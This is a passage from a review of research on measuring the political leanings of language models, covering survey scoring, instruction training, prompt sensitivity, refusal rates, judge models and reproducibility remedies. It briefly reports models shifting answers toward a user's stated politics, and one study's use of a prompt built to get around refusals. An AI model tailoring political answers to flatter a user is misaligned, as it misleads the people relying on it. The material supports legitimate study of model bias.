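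They needed the whole distribution because their score compares it with the distribution of human answers. The score uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. If people answered the climate question 10, 40, 35 and 15 percent, from "very confident" to "not at all confident", their running totals after each of the first three answers would be 10, 50 and 85 percent. The model's are 25, 85 and 95 percent. The gaps are 15, 35 and 10 points, which add up to 60 points, or 0.60 steps. The largest possible distance on a four-point scale is 3 steps, so the score is 1 − 0.60 ÷ 3, or 0.80.

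If the researcher had recorded only the model's most probable answer, the distribution would have been 100 percent "somewhat confident" and the score would have been 0.75. The difference could be larger for a model that spreads its answers widely.

The distribution also changed how Santurkar and colleagues interpreted text-davinci-003. The model typically gave more than 99 percent of the probability to a single answer, and its approval of Joe Biden was nearly total. It reproduced almost none of the disagreement among real Democrats, though it would have seemed to represent them very well if judged only by its top answers. Researchers could also have found this lack of variation by sampling, since nearly all of 100 replies would have been the same.

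Researchers can no longer check these results on the original OpenAI models through the standard API, because OpenAI shut down all six models used in the study on 4 January 2024, less than a year after the paper appeared. The other three were Jurassic-1 models, which Michaelov and colleagues describe as deprecated. Researchers can still use the questions and human answers, and can apply the scoring method to any model that supplies probabilities or enough samples.

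### Before and after instruction training

OpinionQA also shows why researchers want to examine a model at more than one stage of its training. Developers first train a base model to continue text from a very large collection. They then teach it to follow instructions, often using replies that people wrote or rated. If a model leans left, either stage could be the cause.

Santurkar and colleagues compared base models with models that had gone through this second stage. The answers of davinci, a base model, matched those of liberals and conservatives almost equally well, with scores of 0.774 and 0.773. The answers of text-davinci-003 matched both groups less well, especially conservatives, with scores of 0.721 for liberals and 0.683 for conservatives.

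Human feedback may not explain all of the model's shift towards liberals. Text-davinci-003 was an improved version of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had built on code-davinci-002 rather than davinci, so some of the change in scores could come from that different model. Santurkar and colleagues also warn that they may have misclassified some models, such as AI21's j1-grande, because the companies' descriptions were incomplete.

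Many developers of open-weight models publish the base model with the chat model built from it, which removes most of this doubt. OpenAI offered two later base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, but scheduled them for shutdown on 28 September 2026.

### When the most probable label is not the written answer

Researchers who survey a model through its token probabilities assume that the most probable label is the answer the model would give in writing. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested this with 414 OpinionQA questions on public issues and six open-weight chat models, three sizes of Llama 2 and three models from Mistral AI. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders, then compared the most probable label with the option the model chose in its written reply.

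The two disagreed in 66.2 percent of cases in the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, and in 13.3 percent in the largest, which has 70 billion. Refusals explain much of the disagreement. The smallest model refused 51.4 percent of the time, either by choosing the "Refused" option or by declining to answer. But a considerable number of mismatches did not involve refusals.

Santurkar and colleagues had found refusal rates as low as 1 to 2 percent in models trained on human feedback. They tested different models, so the results don't contradict each other. They also measured refusals differently, using the probability of the "Refused" label, which can be low even when a model is about to write that it has no personal opinions.

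Stricter instructions, such as telling the model to start its answer with a single letter, reduced the mismatch in five of the six models. Showing the model a sample answer often increased it. When the sample ended in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model gave C the highest probability about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32.1 percent under the strictest instruction without a sample. A researcher could easily have mistaken this preference for C as a political opinion.

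Written answers also changed less than the most probable labels when Wang and colleagues shuffled the options, in every model except Mixtral. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports the same advantage for written answers under a wider range of changes to the prompt. In that paper, the two methods were about equally robust only for Mistral, whose most probable labels matched its written answers.

This weakens one argument for open weights. If written replies are a better guide to what users will read, researchers can also collect them from a closed API. But Wang and colleagues needed both the probabilities and the text to measure the mismatch. Open weights also let researchers calculate the probability of a complete answer, such as "somewhat confident", instead of a single letter. Wang and colleagues call for more tests of whether such methods match the written replies more closely.

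These mismatch rates come from models released in 2023 and may be lower for current models, since the larger Llama 2 models did better. Models that reason before answering pose a different problem, because their first token is part of the reasoning rather than the answer.

### Looking inside a model and training it further

As a model processes a prompt, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can record these while the model answers some questions about abortion and refuses others. They can then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict refusals from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about whether the model will refuse, but not that the model uses that information. To test whether it does, researchers can alter the activations and see whether the model still refuses.

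None of this is possible with a closed service that returns only text, and Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model whose provider supplies its internal states. Researchers without powerful hardware can do such work on open-weight models because the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a similar European project give them free access to the internal states of widely used ones on shared machines.

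Researchers can test more directly where a model's opinions come from by training it further. A team could train one copy of a model on conservative newspaper editorials and another on liberal ones, then give both the same questionnaire. Since the copies started out identical, any difference in their answers larger than the variation between repeated training runs would have to come from the editorials.

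OpenAI has sold a version of this service for years but is shutting it down. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never trained a model on its self-serve platform have been unable to start, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers won't be able to train new ones. Models that customers have already trained will run only until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on.

### What the weights don't show

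Researchers can't read a model's training data from its weights. Suppose an open-weight model agrees with most of the left-wing propositions in the Political Compass Test. Its developer may have trained it on many left-leaning texts, on web pages that discuss the test, or on replies written by a GPT model. If the data are secret, an outsider has no reliable way to decide between these explanations. Michaelov and colleagues warn that overlap between training and test material can drastically change a model's behaviour, and that it confounds the results when researchers don't know how much overlap there is.

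Dong and colleagues note that others may be able to reproduce a study of an open-weight model but can't train the model again, because they lack the data, code and other details they would need.

With a fully open model such as OLMo, researchers could also search the training data for the propositions, or give the questionnaire to its checkpoints to find out when a political lean appeared. Pythia, another fully open family, includes versions trained from different random starting points. If these versions answered a political question differently, chance in training would have influenced the answer as well as the data.

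### Why the same weights can give different answers

Two teams can run the same file and still get slightly different results because computers round numbers. For example, if a machine that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A graphics processor adds many numbers, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software version and how many prompts it handles together.

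These differences are usually tiny and hardly affect a distribution of answers. They matter more when a researcher sets the temperature to zero and records only the top answer. If two options have probabilities of 40.01 and 40.00 percent, a small rounding difference can reverse the choice. In a longer reply, one changed token early can lead to quite different text.

Reduced precision, or quantization, can have a larger effect because it changes the weights. To save memory, users store each weight with fewer digits. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only about 4 at 4 bits. Two papers that both name "Llama 3.1 8B" may therefore have tested different weights. Stoltz and colleagues include precision among the features that social scientists should consider when they choose a model.

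Michaelov and colleagues call such differences in hardware, software and precision a substantial source of irreproducibility, but they don't estimate the effect on opinion surveys. The problem affects closed models too, and their providers rarely disclose the settings. With open weights, researchers can at least record their settings and reuse them. In a comparison by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, a copy of Llama on the researchers' own computers labelled texts more consistently than crowd workers did, which is somewhat encouraging.

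### Open-weight models on someone else's computer

Many researchers don't run open-weight models themselves, particularly the largest ones. They pay a hosting company and send prompts through its API. The host may reduce the model's numerical precision, add instructions or move to a newer version, so researchers face some of the same uncertainty as with a closed model.

Dong and colleagues warn that a service hosting open-weight models may not be running the model it names, so Michaelov and colleagues seem too generous when they write that these services all solve the versioning problem. Renting a bare server and loading a downloaded model onto it is safer, because the researcher then controls the weights and the settings. Someone who uses a hosted API can run a sample of the questions on a downloaded copy and compare the answers. But this check requires hardware that can run the model, and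 researchers often use a host because they lack it.

Incomplete descriptions cause similar confusion but are easier to avoid. Dong and colleagues found that 19 percent of mentions of open-weight models in computational linguistics papers give no parameter count. Without one, "Llama 2" could mean a model with 7 billion parameters or one with 70 billion. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the smaller model refused about half of the questions and the larger one refused fewer than one in ten. A reader who downloads the wrong size could fail to reproduce a correct result, even though both models remain freely available.

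### Open models with a closed judge

A study that surveys only open-weight models can still depend on a closed judge model, such as gpt-3.5-turbo, which David Rozado used in 2024. Once OpenAI shuts the judge down, other teams have to use a different one, which can change the result.

Suppose a team collects 1,000 replies from Llama, and GPT-3.5 labels 600 of them as agreeing with a set of left-wing statements. A second team runs the same weights with the same settings and gets the same replies, but its newer judge model labels only 560 as agreeing. The result is now 56 percent instead of 60, although Llama has not changed. If the first team kept each reply with its label, the second team can find the replies that the two judges labeled differently and ask people to read them. Nobody can tell whether the replies or the judge caused the drop if the first team published only the percentage.

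Michaelov and colleagues describe judge models and other automatic ways of scoring text as brittle, noisy and prone to systematic errors. How much this matters depends on the task. In Röttger and colleagues' study, GPT-4 was almost perfect at deciding whether a reply agreed with a proposition, but that is a simpler task than rating how conservative an essay is.

Nobody seems to have counted how often studies of open-weight models rely on closed judges. The audit by Dong and colleagues found that, from 2023 to mid-2026, 57 to 63 percent of papers at each of the three main computational linguistics conferences used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. No more than that can have used one as a judge, and the share could be much lower, because many of these papers tested GPT models directly or used them for other tasks.

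Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by training their own judge. They labelled 2,070 replies by hand and used some of them to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to identify the option chosen in each reply. On replies it had not seen, the model was 99 percent accurate after training on 1,000 examples and 96 percent accurate after training on 80. Without this training, its accuracy was 35 percent, or 72 percent when the prompt included four worked examples. A simple search for matching text was 55 percent accurate.

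The trained classifier is public, so other teams can repeat the scoring as long as someone keeps the file. But it was trained on replies from five models, so a team using it on a newer model would need to label some of that model's replies by hand to check that it still worked.

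## Do findings about GPT models hold for other models?

Researchers sometimes cite studies of GPT models as evidence about language models in general. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), for example, write in the introduction to *Navigating the digital spectrum* that chat models often land on the libertarian left of the Political Compass. The two studies they cite, by Hartmann and colleagues and by Motoki and colleagues, tested only GPT-3.5.

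Findings about GPT models partly hold for other models. When researchers put the same questions to several model families, most of the models lean left of centre, whoever made them. But the models differ a lot in how strongly they lean, what positions they take on particular issues, how sensitive they are to wording and how often they decline to answer. Sometimes even two versions of GPT differ a lot in these ways.

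### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

The smallest generalisation is from one GPT model to the next. Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, gave the Political Compass Test 100 times to the March 2023 snapshot of each model. They then repeated the test, telling the models to answer from each of four political viewpoints. The table gives average economic scores, from -10 (left) to 10 (right), and average social scores, from -10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian).

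| Assigned viewpoint | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | -6.59, -6.07 | -5.40, -4.74 |
| Libertarian left | -6.34, -6.47 | -6.11, -5.51 |
| Libertarian right | 2.06, 1.88 | 1.78, -3.02 |
| Authoritarian left | -7.10, -2.95 | -6.37, 2.21 |
| Authoritarian right | 2.80, 3.84 | 3.06, 4.86 |

With no assigned viewpoint, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored on the libertarian left. GPT-4 was slightly closer to the centre, and its scores varied about half as much between runs. Across all the viewpoints, GPT-4 chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" 3 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for GPT-3.5.

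The models differed more when they were asked to play a role. GPT-4 landed in the correct quadrant all four times, while GPT-3.5 stayed libertarian when playing an authoritarian leftist and turned authoritarian when playing a libertarian rightist. (Weber and colleagues report three failures, but their averages show only these two.) A researcher who had tested only GPT-3.5 could have concluded that language models can't imitate some political views, which GPT-4's results would have disproved within weeks.

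Even the similarity between the two default positions may not hold for later snapshots. Faulborn and colleagues tested the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 and a January 2024 snapshot of GPT-3.5, and mostly let them answer in their own words. GPT-3.5 was still clearly on the left, but GPT-4 was near the centre.

The questions and the answer format had also changed, so the snapshots may not explain all of this. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had found that GPT-4's June snapshot declined most opinion questions. This may be part of the reason GPT-4 looks centrist, because neutral replies move a model's score towards zero in the scoring by Faulborn and colleagues.

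### Which way do other models lean?

Faulborn and colleagues compared the two GPT models with nine open-weight models from the Falcon, Llama and Mistral families. They combined the Political Compass propositions with items from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey of social attitudes. They used three versions of each statement, the original and GPT-4's two rewrites, each with ten introductions, for a total of 30 prompts per statement.

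Their score separates political agreement from a tendency to agree with any statement, so a model that agrees with everything gets zero. For left-wing and right-wing statements separately, they subtract the share of answers that disagree from the share that agree. The final score is the right-wing result minus the left-wing result, divided by two. For example, a model that agrees with 70 percent of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20 percent has a left-wing result of 0.5. If it agrees with 40 percent of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50 percent, its right-wing result is -0.1. Its final score is (-0.1 - 0.5) ÷ 2, or -0.3, which is moderately left.

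None of the eleven models was clearly right-wing. In all three open-weight families, the chat versions were further left than the base models, which scored near zero. This is better evidence about the effect of instruction training than the comparison of davinci with text-davinci-003, which were built on different base models. The positions of the open-weight base models are uncertain, though. The smallest Llama 2 base model looked moderately left-wing after one introduction and strongly right-wing after another.

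The choice of questionnaire also mattered, as the Political Compass made GPT-3.5's lean look stronger than the World Values Survey items did. For instance, GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass proposition that people who refuse to work should not expect society's support, but also with a World Values Survey item that the government should do more to provide for everyone.

*Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) covers many more models, 43 from 19 families, released between April 2023 and September 2024. The researchers asked the models about American elections, immigration, abortion and which party handles issues better. Scores run from -1 (always Republican) to 1 (always Democratic) and move toward 0 when a model's answers are inconsistent. A model that gives eight Democratic answers, one Republican and one neutral would score 0.70 by simple difference, but the adjustment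 for inconsistency reduces this to about 0.29.

Of the 41 models with usable scores, 29 were at zero or on the Democratic (positive) side, and the average was 0.23. This supports a general tendency to the left, but 12 models were slightly on the Republican side, so a given model may not lean left. Models from the same company can also differ widely. Google's closed Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.80, while its open-weight Gemma 2 27B had the lowest score, -0.39.

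A newer test, *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), uses role-play instead of survey questions. It puts eight models through 20 political disputes, such as a campaign to form a union at work. Each dispute has four stages, and each stage presses the model harder than the last to take a position. Three judge models rate the replies for ten traits, including egalitarianism and respect for tradition, and the ratings produce a score from -100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal).

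Seven models leaned left, with average scores between 25 and 39. GPT-5.4-mini was in the middle at 29. xAI's Grok 4.1 was the exception at -7.8, but its scores varied so much between disputes that this was not significantly different from zero. Elsewhere in the paper, Khetan and Khetan give Grok scores of -22.7 and -17.8, and one of their tables puts Gemini at 14 instead of 28. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight, although Grok is furthest right in each set.

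Khetan and Khetan had the judges rate a deliberately balanced reply, and it scored 15.5 on average, so zero is also not a neutral point on this scale. Measured from 15.5, most of the left-leaning models are closer to balance than they seem, and Grok is further from it.

Agreement on the overall direction hides disagreement on policy. The table shows the main position that six of the models took in five disputes.

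| Proposal | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Llama | DeepSeek | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 minimum wage | support | oppose | mixed or oppose | mixed or conditional | conditional support | oppose |
| Halfway house in the neighbourhood | support | oppose | conditional support | conditional support | conditional support | oppose |
| Carbon tax for green energy | support | conditional support | mixed or conditional | moved towards support | oppose | oppose |
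| Letting speakers with "extreme views" give a talk | support | support | support | support | support | support |
| Gender theory in elementary school | mixed or oppose | oppose | oppose | oppose | oppose | strongly oppose |

Unlike the other models in the study, including the two Qwen models, GPT supported the first three proposals without qualification. Someone who tested only GPT would have been roughly right that most models lean left, but wrong to expect them to support a $25 minimum wage. The study used only one dispute per topic, so the models might have taken different positions in a different scenario.

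The evidence for a shared left lean comes from American survey questions, the World Values Survey, role-play and, in *Large Means Left*, a German voting-advice tool, so the lean is unlikely to be an artifact of the Political Compass. Grok is the main exception. Khetan and Khetan describe it as tuned for more assertive and "anti-woke" answers, which suggests that the usual lean depends partly on developers' choices.

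### Do larger models lean further left?

Findings differ on whether a model's size affects its political leaning. *Large Means Left* reports that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were on average 9 percent of the way from the centre of the German parliament to its left edge, compared with 14 percent for models with 32 billion parameters and 22 percent for larger ones. Faulborn and colleagues found little difference between the sizes of Llama and Falcon they tested, and Peng and colleagues found no significant effect of size among open-weight models.

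The study by Debevc and colleagues helps explain the disagreement. They gave the Political Compass Test in 14 languages to four sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. For each model, they sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels, option order and other prompt features, and tested each combination at three levels of numerical precision. They read the token probabilities of the answer labels directly, so random token sampling did not affect the results.

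The table shows how often each model's most probable answer pointed towards the libertarian left when the model was assigned no viewpoint. A model that ignored the propositions would score 50 percent.

| Model | Economic items | Social items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 55% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59% | 60% |
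| Qwen 3 14B | 65% | 64% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67% | 69% |

The smallest Gemma lands near the centre of the compass, but its answers hardly depend on the content of the propositions, so calling it centrist would be a mistake. Larger models respond more to the content, and their answers show a lean.

A study that presents the quiz's options in only one order could report a political position for a model that was only choosing the first answer. Debevc and colleagues worked out the quiz's hidden scoring rule by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. They calculate that a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0 on the economic axis and 4.36 on the social axis, which looks authoritarian. They reversed the labels and the order of the options so that such habits would cancel out.

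This makes a size effect plausible within a family, at least up to about 30 billion parameters. Faulborn and colleagues may have missed it because they mainly compared models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Peng and colleagues sorted models from many families into three broad groups, so they would probably have detected only a strong effect. In *Large Means Left*, the two models above 32 billion parameters are both Llamas, so its overall averages partly compare families. But the larger Llamas also leaned further left than the smaller ones.

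None of these studies can show whether the trend continues in the largest closed models, because developers don't publish the sizes of those models. A finding about GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence of how an 8-billion-parameter model will behave, and researchers who work with open weights most often use small models.

### Sensitivity to wording

In the classic demonstration that small changes in wording matter, Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model about the 62 Political Compass propositions in January 2024. They asked in ten slightly different ways, such as requesting the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another for 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so for 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its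 "view".

Both models stayed on the libertarian left throughout, but their positions within it varied. GPT-3.5's economic score was -1.5 with one wording and -3.2 with another, while Mistral's ranged from -3.6 to -6.0. Each model's two most distant positions were further apart than Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions on the same test in 2020.

When Röttger and colleagues asked for a short opinion piece instead of a multiple-choice answer, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched in the opposite direction on any proposition. The main finding about format therefore held for both models, although the affected propositions and the number of contradictions differed.

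Researchers disagree on whether GPT-3.5 is unusually unstable. Faulborn and colleagues found that the way they introduced the statement affected GPT-3.5 more than any other chat model they tested. An earlier study by Feng and colleagues found it the most stable of 14 models. The two teams used different paraphrases, compared GPT-3.5 with different models, and may have tested different versions of it, so a model's stability may depend on the test.

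The best recent comparison is *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models on pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The questions covered ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, and the models answered both on a five-point scale and in free text. In both formats, every model's answers moved towards the political side that uses the term in the question.

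The size of the effect varied much more. The wording reversed which side a model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven open-weight models and in 4.2 percent for the three closed ones. This difference doesn't mean that closed models are steadier in general, because the three differed widely in the multiple-choice version. The rate there was 20.9 percent for GPT-6 Luna and at most 0.9 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The closed average of 7.3 percent in that format is far from all three rates, and GPT-6 Luna was closer to the open-weight average of 24.0 percent.

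Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also told the models about the user. When the user was a self-described liberal or conservative, the answers moved towards that user's politics in every model with enough usable replies. The gap between answers to liberals and conservatives was 0.68 points for GPT-6 Luna, 0.61 for Claude, and 0.83 to 1.48 for the open-weight models. Race, gender, age and education had little effect. A study of GPT alone would have predicted the direction of the political effect but underestimated its size in the open-weight models.

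Common precautions can also work differently across model families. Many researchers set the temperature to zero to get steadier answers, but Debevc and colleagues found that lowering the temperature made little difference to Gemma and made Qwen's positions depend more on the wording of the prompt. They also found that quantization had the smallest effect of the factors they varied in the four largest models, while changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

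### Willingness to answer

Some of the largest differences between models are in how often they give a valid answer. In another experiment, Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the Political Compass propositions and the four options but did not require them to choose one. Both GPT-4 snapshots and one GPT-3.5 snapshot gave no valid answers, and the other GPT-3.5 snapshot gave one. Two Mistral models gave valid answers to 75.8 and 71.0 percent of the propositions. Llama 2 ranged from 6.5 percent in its smallest version to 45.2 percent in the 13-billion-parameter one.

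Zephyr, an open-weight model that other developers built on Mistral, also gave no valid answers. The Mistral models that answered most often are also open-weight and have the same number of parameters, so the difference most likely comes from later training.

Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid answers and found that 95 stressed the model's inability to hold an opinion, but 63 went on to present arguments for both sides. Only six refused to answer. The quiz has no category for any of these replies, so a researcher has to discard them or push the model to choose.

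Pressing for an answer worked on some models but not others. When the prompt demanded a valid answer, GPT-3.5 gave one at least 80.6 percent of the time, while GPT-4 hardly ever did. Llama 2 complied with a plain instruction but stopped answering when the prompt added that the user would lose their job if it didn't. A prompt developed for GPT-3.5 could therefore have yielded almost no valid answers from another model.

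The pattern partly persists in later models. Peng and colleagues obtained usable answers to 76 percent of questions from open-weight models and 45 percent from closed ones, even after retrying failed questions with a prompt designed to get around refusals. In 2026, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that all three closed models initially refused more than 1 percent of questions that came with a user's biography, while the open-weight models other than Llama refused less than 1 percent. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9 percent.

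Missing answers can also distort the results. Even after retries, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59 percent of the biography prompts, and it failed more often when the user was conservative. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left the model out of that part of the analysis. Averaging the remaining answers would have given liberal users too much weight.

### Even-handedness between countries

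The studies so far mostly concern left and right in Western politics. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge two countries by the same standard. They invented violations of international law and presented each one twice, swapping the attacker and the target. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored from 0 to 15 how unequally the two replies treated the countries.

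The seven models came from the United States, France and China. All were open-weight, including two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. All seven treated pairs of countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional countries or pairs without a recent conflict. The difference in unfairness ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma 4 to 2.11 for one of the Qwen 3.5 models.

The fictional and peaceful pairs serve as controls, because a model's replies can differ for no political reason. The smaller GPT-OSS model scored 4.53 on the tense pairs, one of the worst results. But it also scored 3.75 on the control pairs, so most of its inconsistency had little to do with conflict between the countries.

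Model families also failed in different ways. The two Qwen models dismissed the scenario as false for one country but not the other in 22.3 and 14.2 percent of the tense pairs. No other model did so in more than 2.8 percent. The larger GPT-OSS model often refused both versions, which the scoring counts as equal treatment, so its low score of 2.87 partly reflects these refusals.

Qwen was more uneven when China was involved, by 1.63 and 2.43 points. The increase was at most 0.55 points for every other model, including MiniMax, which is also Chinese. Peng and colleagues found no significant link between a model's region and its lean on American issues. Questions about American parties may not cover the topics on which a developer's country matters, and even on those topics, a result for one Chinese model family may not hold for another.

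### Why comparisons of open and closed models mislead

Publishing a model's weights can't change its answers, because the same weights compute the same probabilities whoever holds them. If open-weight and closed models answer differently, the cause must be something else that tends to accompany publication.

Peng and colleagues compared open-weight and closed models and found that openness did not predict political lean. They could not include model size, an obvious factor, because they knew it only for the open-weight models. The result is a useful description of the models they compared, but a difference in size could have hidden or offset a difference in training.

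In *Framing the Narrative*, the closed models had a lower reversal rate than the open-weight models, but this could partly be because they are newer. All three closed models date from 2026, while only two of the seven open-weight models do, and Falcon 3 and Mistral Large date from 2024.

Safety training and filters affect which answers a study can use. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues excluded refusals when they measured political positions, so their results for a cautious model describe only the questions it answered. The free-text replies of closed models were also harder to classify. Pairs of judge models agreed on whether a reply was for, against or neutral in 40 to 58 percent of cases for closed models, compared with 70 to 78 percent for open-weight models. Some of the apparent difference between closed and open-weight models may therefore come from the judges.

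Which model looks more willing to take sides can also depend on the language of the test. In *Large Means Left*, a model called S1 gave 21 neutral answers to the 38 German statements and none to the English translations, while DeepSeek R1 was more neutral in English.

Researchers often repeat an analysis with a varied set of models as a precaution. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), which uses GPT-4o to rate how partisan news programmes are, repeats the ratings with two closed models (Grok and Gemini) and two open-weight ones (Llama 4 and DeepSeek). The researchers chose these models partly because earlier work had found different political leanings in them. This is a good check on whether a conclusion depends on GPT-4o, but it can't show why two models disagree, since they also differ in size, age and training.

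To find the causes, researchers need comparisons in which as little as possible changes at once.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Base and chat versions of one open-weight model | size and initial training | an effect of instruction or safety training |
| Several sizes from one generation of a family | developer and, roughly, training method | an effect of size |
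| Two generations of a family at the same size | developer and size | an effect of newer data or methods |
| One downloaded model with and without an added filter or hidden instruction | the weights | an effect of the surrounding service |
| The same questions in two languages | the model | an effect of language |

Existing studies cover parts of this design. Faulborn and colleagues compared base and chat models, and Debevc and colleagues varied size and language. A study that combined all five comparisons would need at least two model families, and preferably many more, because an effect of size in Gemma might not appear in Llama. The study should treat the family as the main unit of evidence. Four sizes of Llama that all lean left probably share much of their training data, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

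Such a study should use several wordings and option orders, ask every question more than once, and report refusals separately from opinions. It should also check the judge models against human readers for each model family, since a judge that interprets Llama's answers accurately may make mistakes with Claude's.

This design only partly works for closed models. Outsiders can vary the language and wording, and can compare dated snapshots while they are available, but they can't remove a provider's filters or test the base model behind a current GPT. OpenAI could do both. Without those tests, outsiders can establish that GPT-6 Luna changes sides more often than Claude Haiku 5.5 when the terminology changes, but not whether the cause is its size, its training or the service around it.

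## What remedies have been proposed, and which failures do they fix?

Researchers have proposed remedies that authors, journals and providers could adopt. Authors and journals can preserve the answers a model gave in a study and identify the model for readers. But nobody can ask a retired model new questions unless its provider keeps offering access or publishes the weights.

| Remedy | Who must act | What it fixes | What it leaves unsolved |
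|---|---|---|---|
| Name the snapshot and access date | Authors | Readers don't know which version gave the answers | The provider can still shut that version down |
| Publish the raw replies | Authors | Others can't recheck the scoring | Nobody can try a new wording |
| Add an open-weight model | Authors | Nothing in the study can be rerun | The closed model may behave differently |
| Require a checklist | Journals | Authors forget to report details | A complete form can describe an unrepeatable study |
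| Keep the weights of retired models | Providers | The model is lost for good | Outsiders still need access |
| Keep serving old models to researchers | Providers | Nobody can put new questions to the model | The provider decides who gets access and for how long |
| Publish the weights | Providers | Drift and shutdown | The training data may stay secret |

### What authors can do

The easiest remedy is to report the exact model snapshot and the date of use, which most papers on closed models don't do. Michaelov and colleagues value this mainly as a warning, because later readers can see from it when they should not expect the same behaviour.

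Even careful people can get version names wrong. The template for *GUIDE-LLM*, a reporting checklist for behavioural and social science, gives "GPT-4o-mini-2024-12-17" as an example of a detailed name. Dong and colleagues list only one GPT-4o mini snapshot, dated 18 July 2024, so the example may be a slip. Researchers can avoid such errors by having their program save the model name that the API returns with each answer.

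Storing the raw replies takes little space. If a team asked all 1,498 OpinionQA questions 100 times and each reply took up one kilobyte, the replies would fill about 150 megabytes. Other researchers could use them to recheck the results, as Cummins did with the original GPT-3 answers from a 2023 study of simulated voters.

Stored replies don't allow checks that need a new prompt, such as Colin Fraser's check of ChatGPT's supposed political bias. A team that expects a model to be shut down should therefore vary the wording of its questions and the order of the options while the model is still available. Ten replies to each of ten wordings will usually be more useful to later readers than 100 replies to one.

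Reducing the number of steps that need a live model also helps. In *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses*, Dunn, Schultz and Musser (2026) call a model "on" the data path if the data pass through it each time someone runs the analysis, and "off" the path if it only produced something durable, such as code. They recommend keeping models off the path where possible and preserving what the models produce.

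A study of GPT's opinions has to use a GPT model because the model's answers are the data. Models used for other tasks in a study are often not needed to repeat it. For example, Faulborn and colleagues had GPT-4 reword statements, and anyone with a copy of the reworded statements can reuse them without GPT-4. A judge model is harder to remove because it has to assess every new reply, but researchers can train and share their own, as Wang and colleagues did.

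### Open models first, or a reason why not

Several researchers want authors to change which models they use, not just how they report them. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) call on psychologists to prioritise open models and standardise their reporting. Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with small, open models and to test whether the whole procedure, including the prompt and the scoring, measures what it should.

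Stoltz and colleagues' advice is meant for tasks that researchers want to repeat many times, such as labelling texts. It suits the choice of a judge model well, because a small model that agrees with human readers is good enough for that job, whoever made it. It is less useful for choosing the model to survey, because some studies are about a particular product.

Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024) argue in *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification* that researchers may use a closed model but must explain why. A team could reasonably say that it tested ChatGPT because many voters use it. Testing only GPT because the API was convenient is much harder to defend if the team wants to draw conclusions about language models in general.

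Requiring authors to explain their choice of model would help most against treating results from GPT as results about all models, because they would have to say whether they were studying GPT or models in general. It wouldn't make their studies easier to repeat.

### What journals and conferences can require

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) presents GUIDE-LLM, which reflects the broadest agreement so far on what authors should report. The team developed it with a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts rates proposals over several rounds. They started with 29 items, revised them after 68 experts had rated them, and put 22 to a vote of 80 experts. Fourteen items passed, each with more than two thirds of the votes (at least 54).

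| Proposed item | Votes out of 80 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and date of access | 80 | Required |
| Exact prompts | 79 | Required |
| Whether the code is shared | 68 | Required |
| Conversation transcripts | 53 | Optional |
| Justification for the choice of model | 43 | Optional |
| Comparison with other models or methods | 39 | Optional |

Transcripts missed the threshold by one vote and became optional. So did the justification that Palmer and colleagues had called for, although one of them, Spirling, helped draft the checklist. According to Feuerriegel and colleagues, several experts said informally that they had voted against items they thought valuable but not relevant to every kind of study. That approach is sensible for a short general checklist, but in research on model values it makes optional the items that would do most to limit overreliance on GPT.

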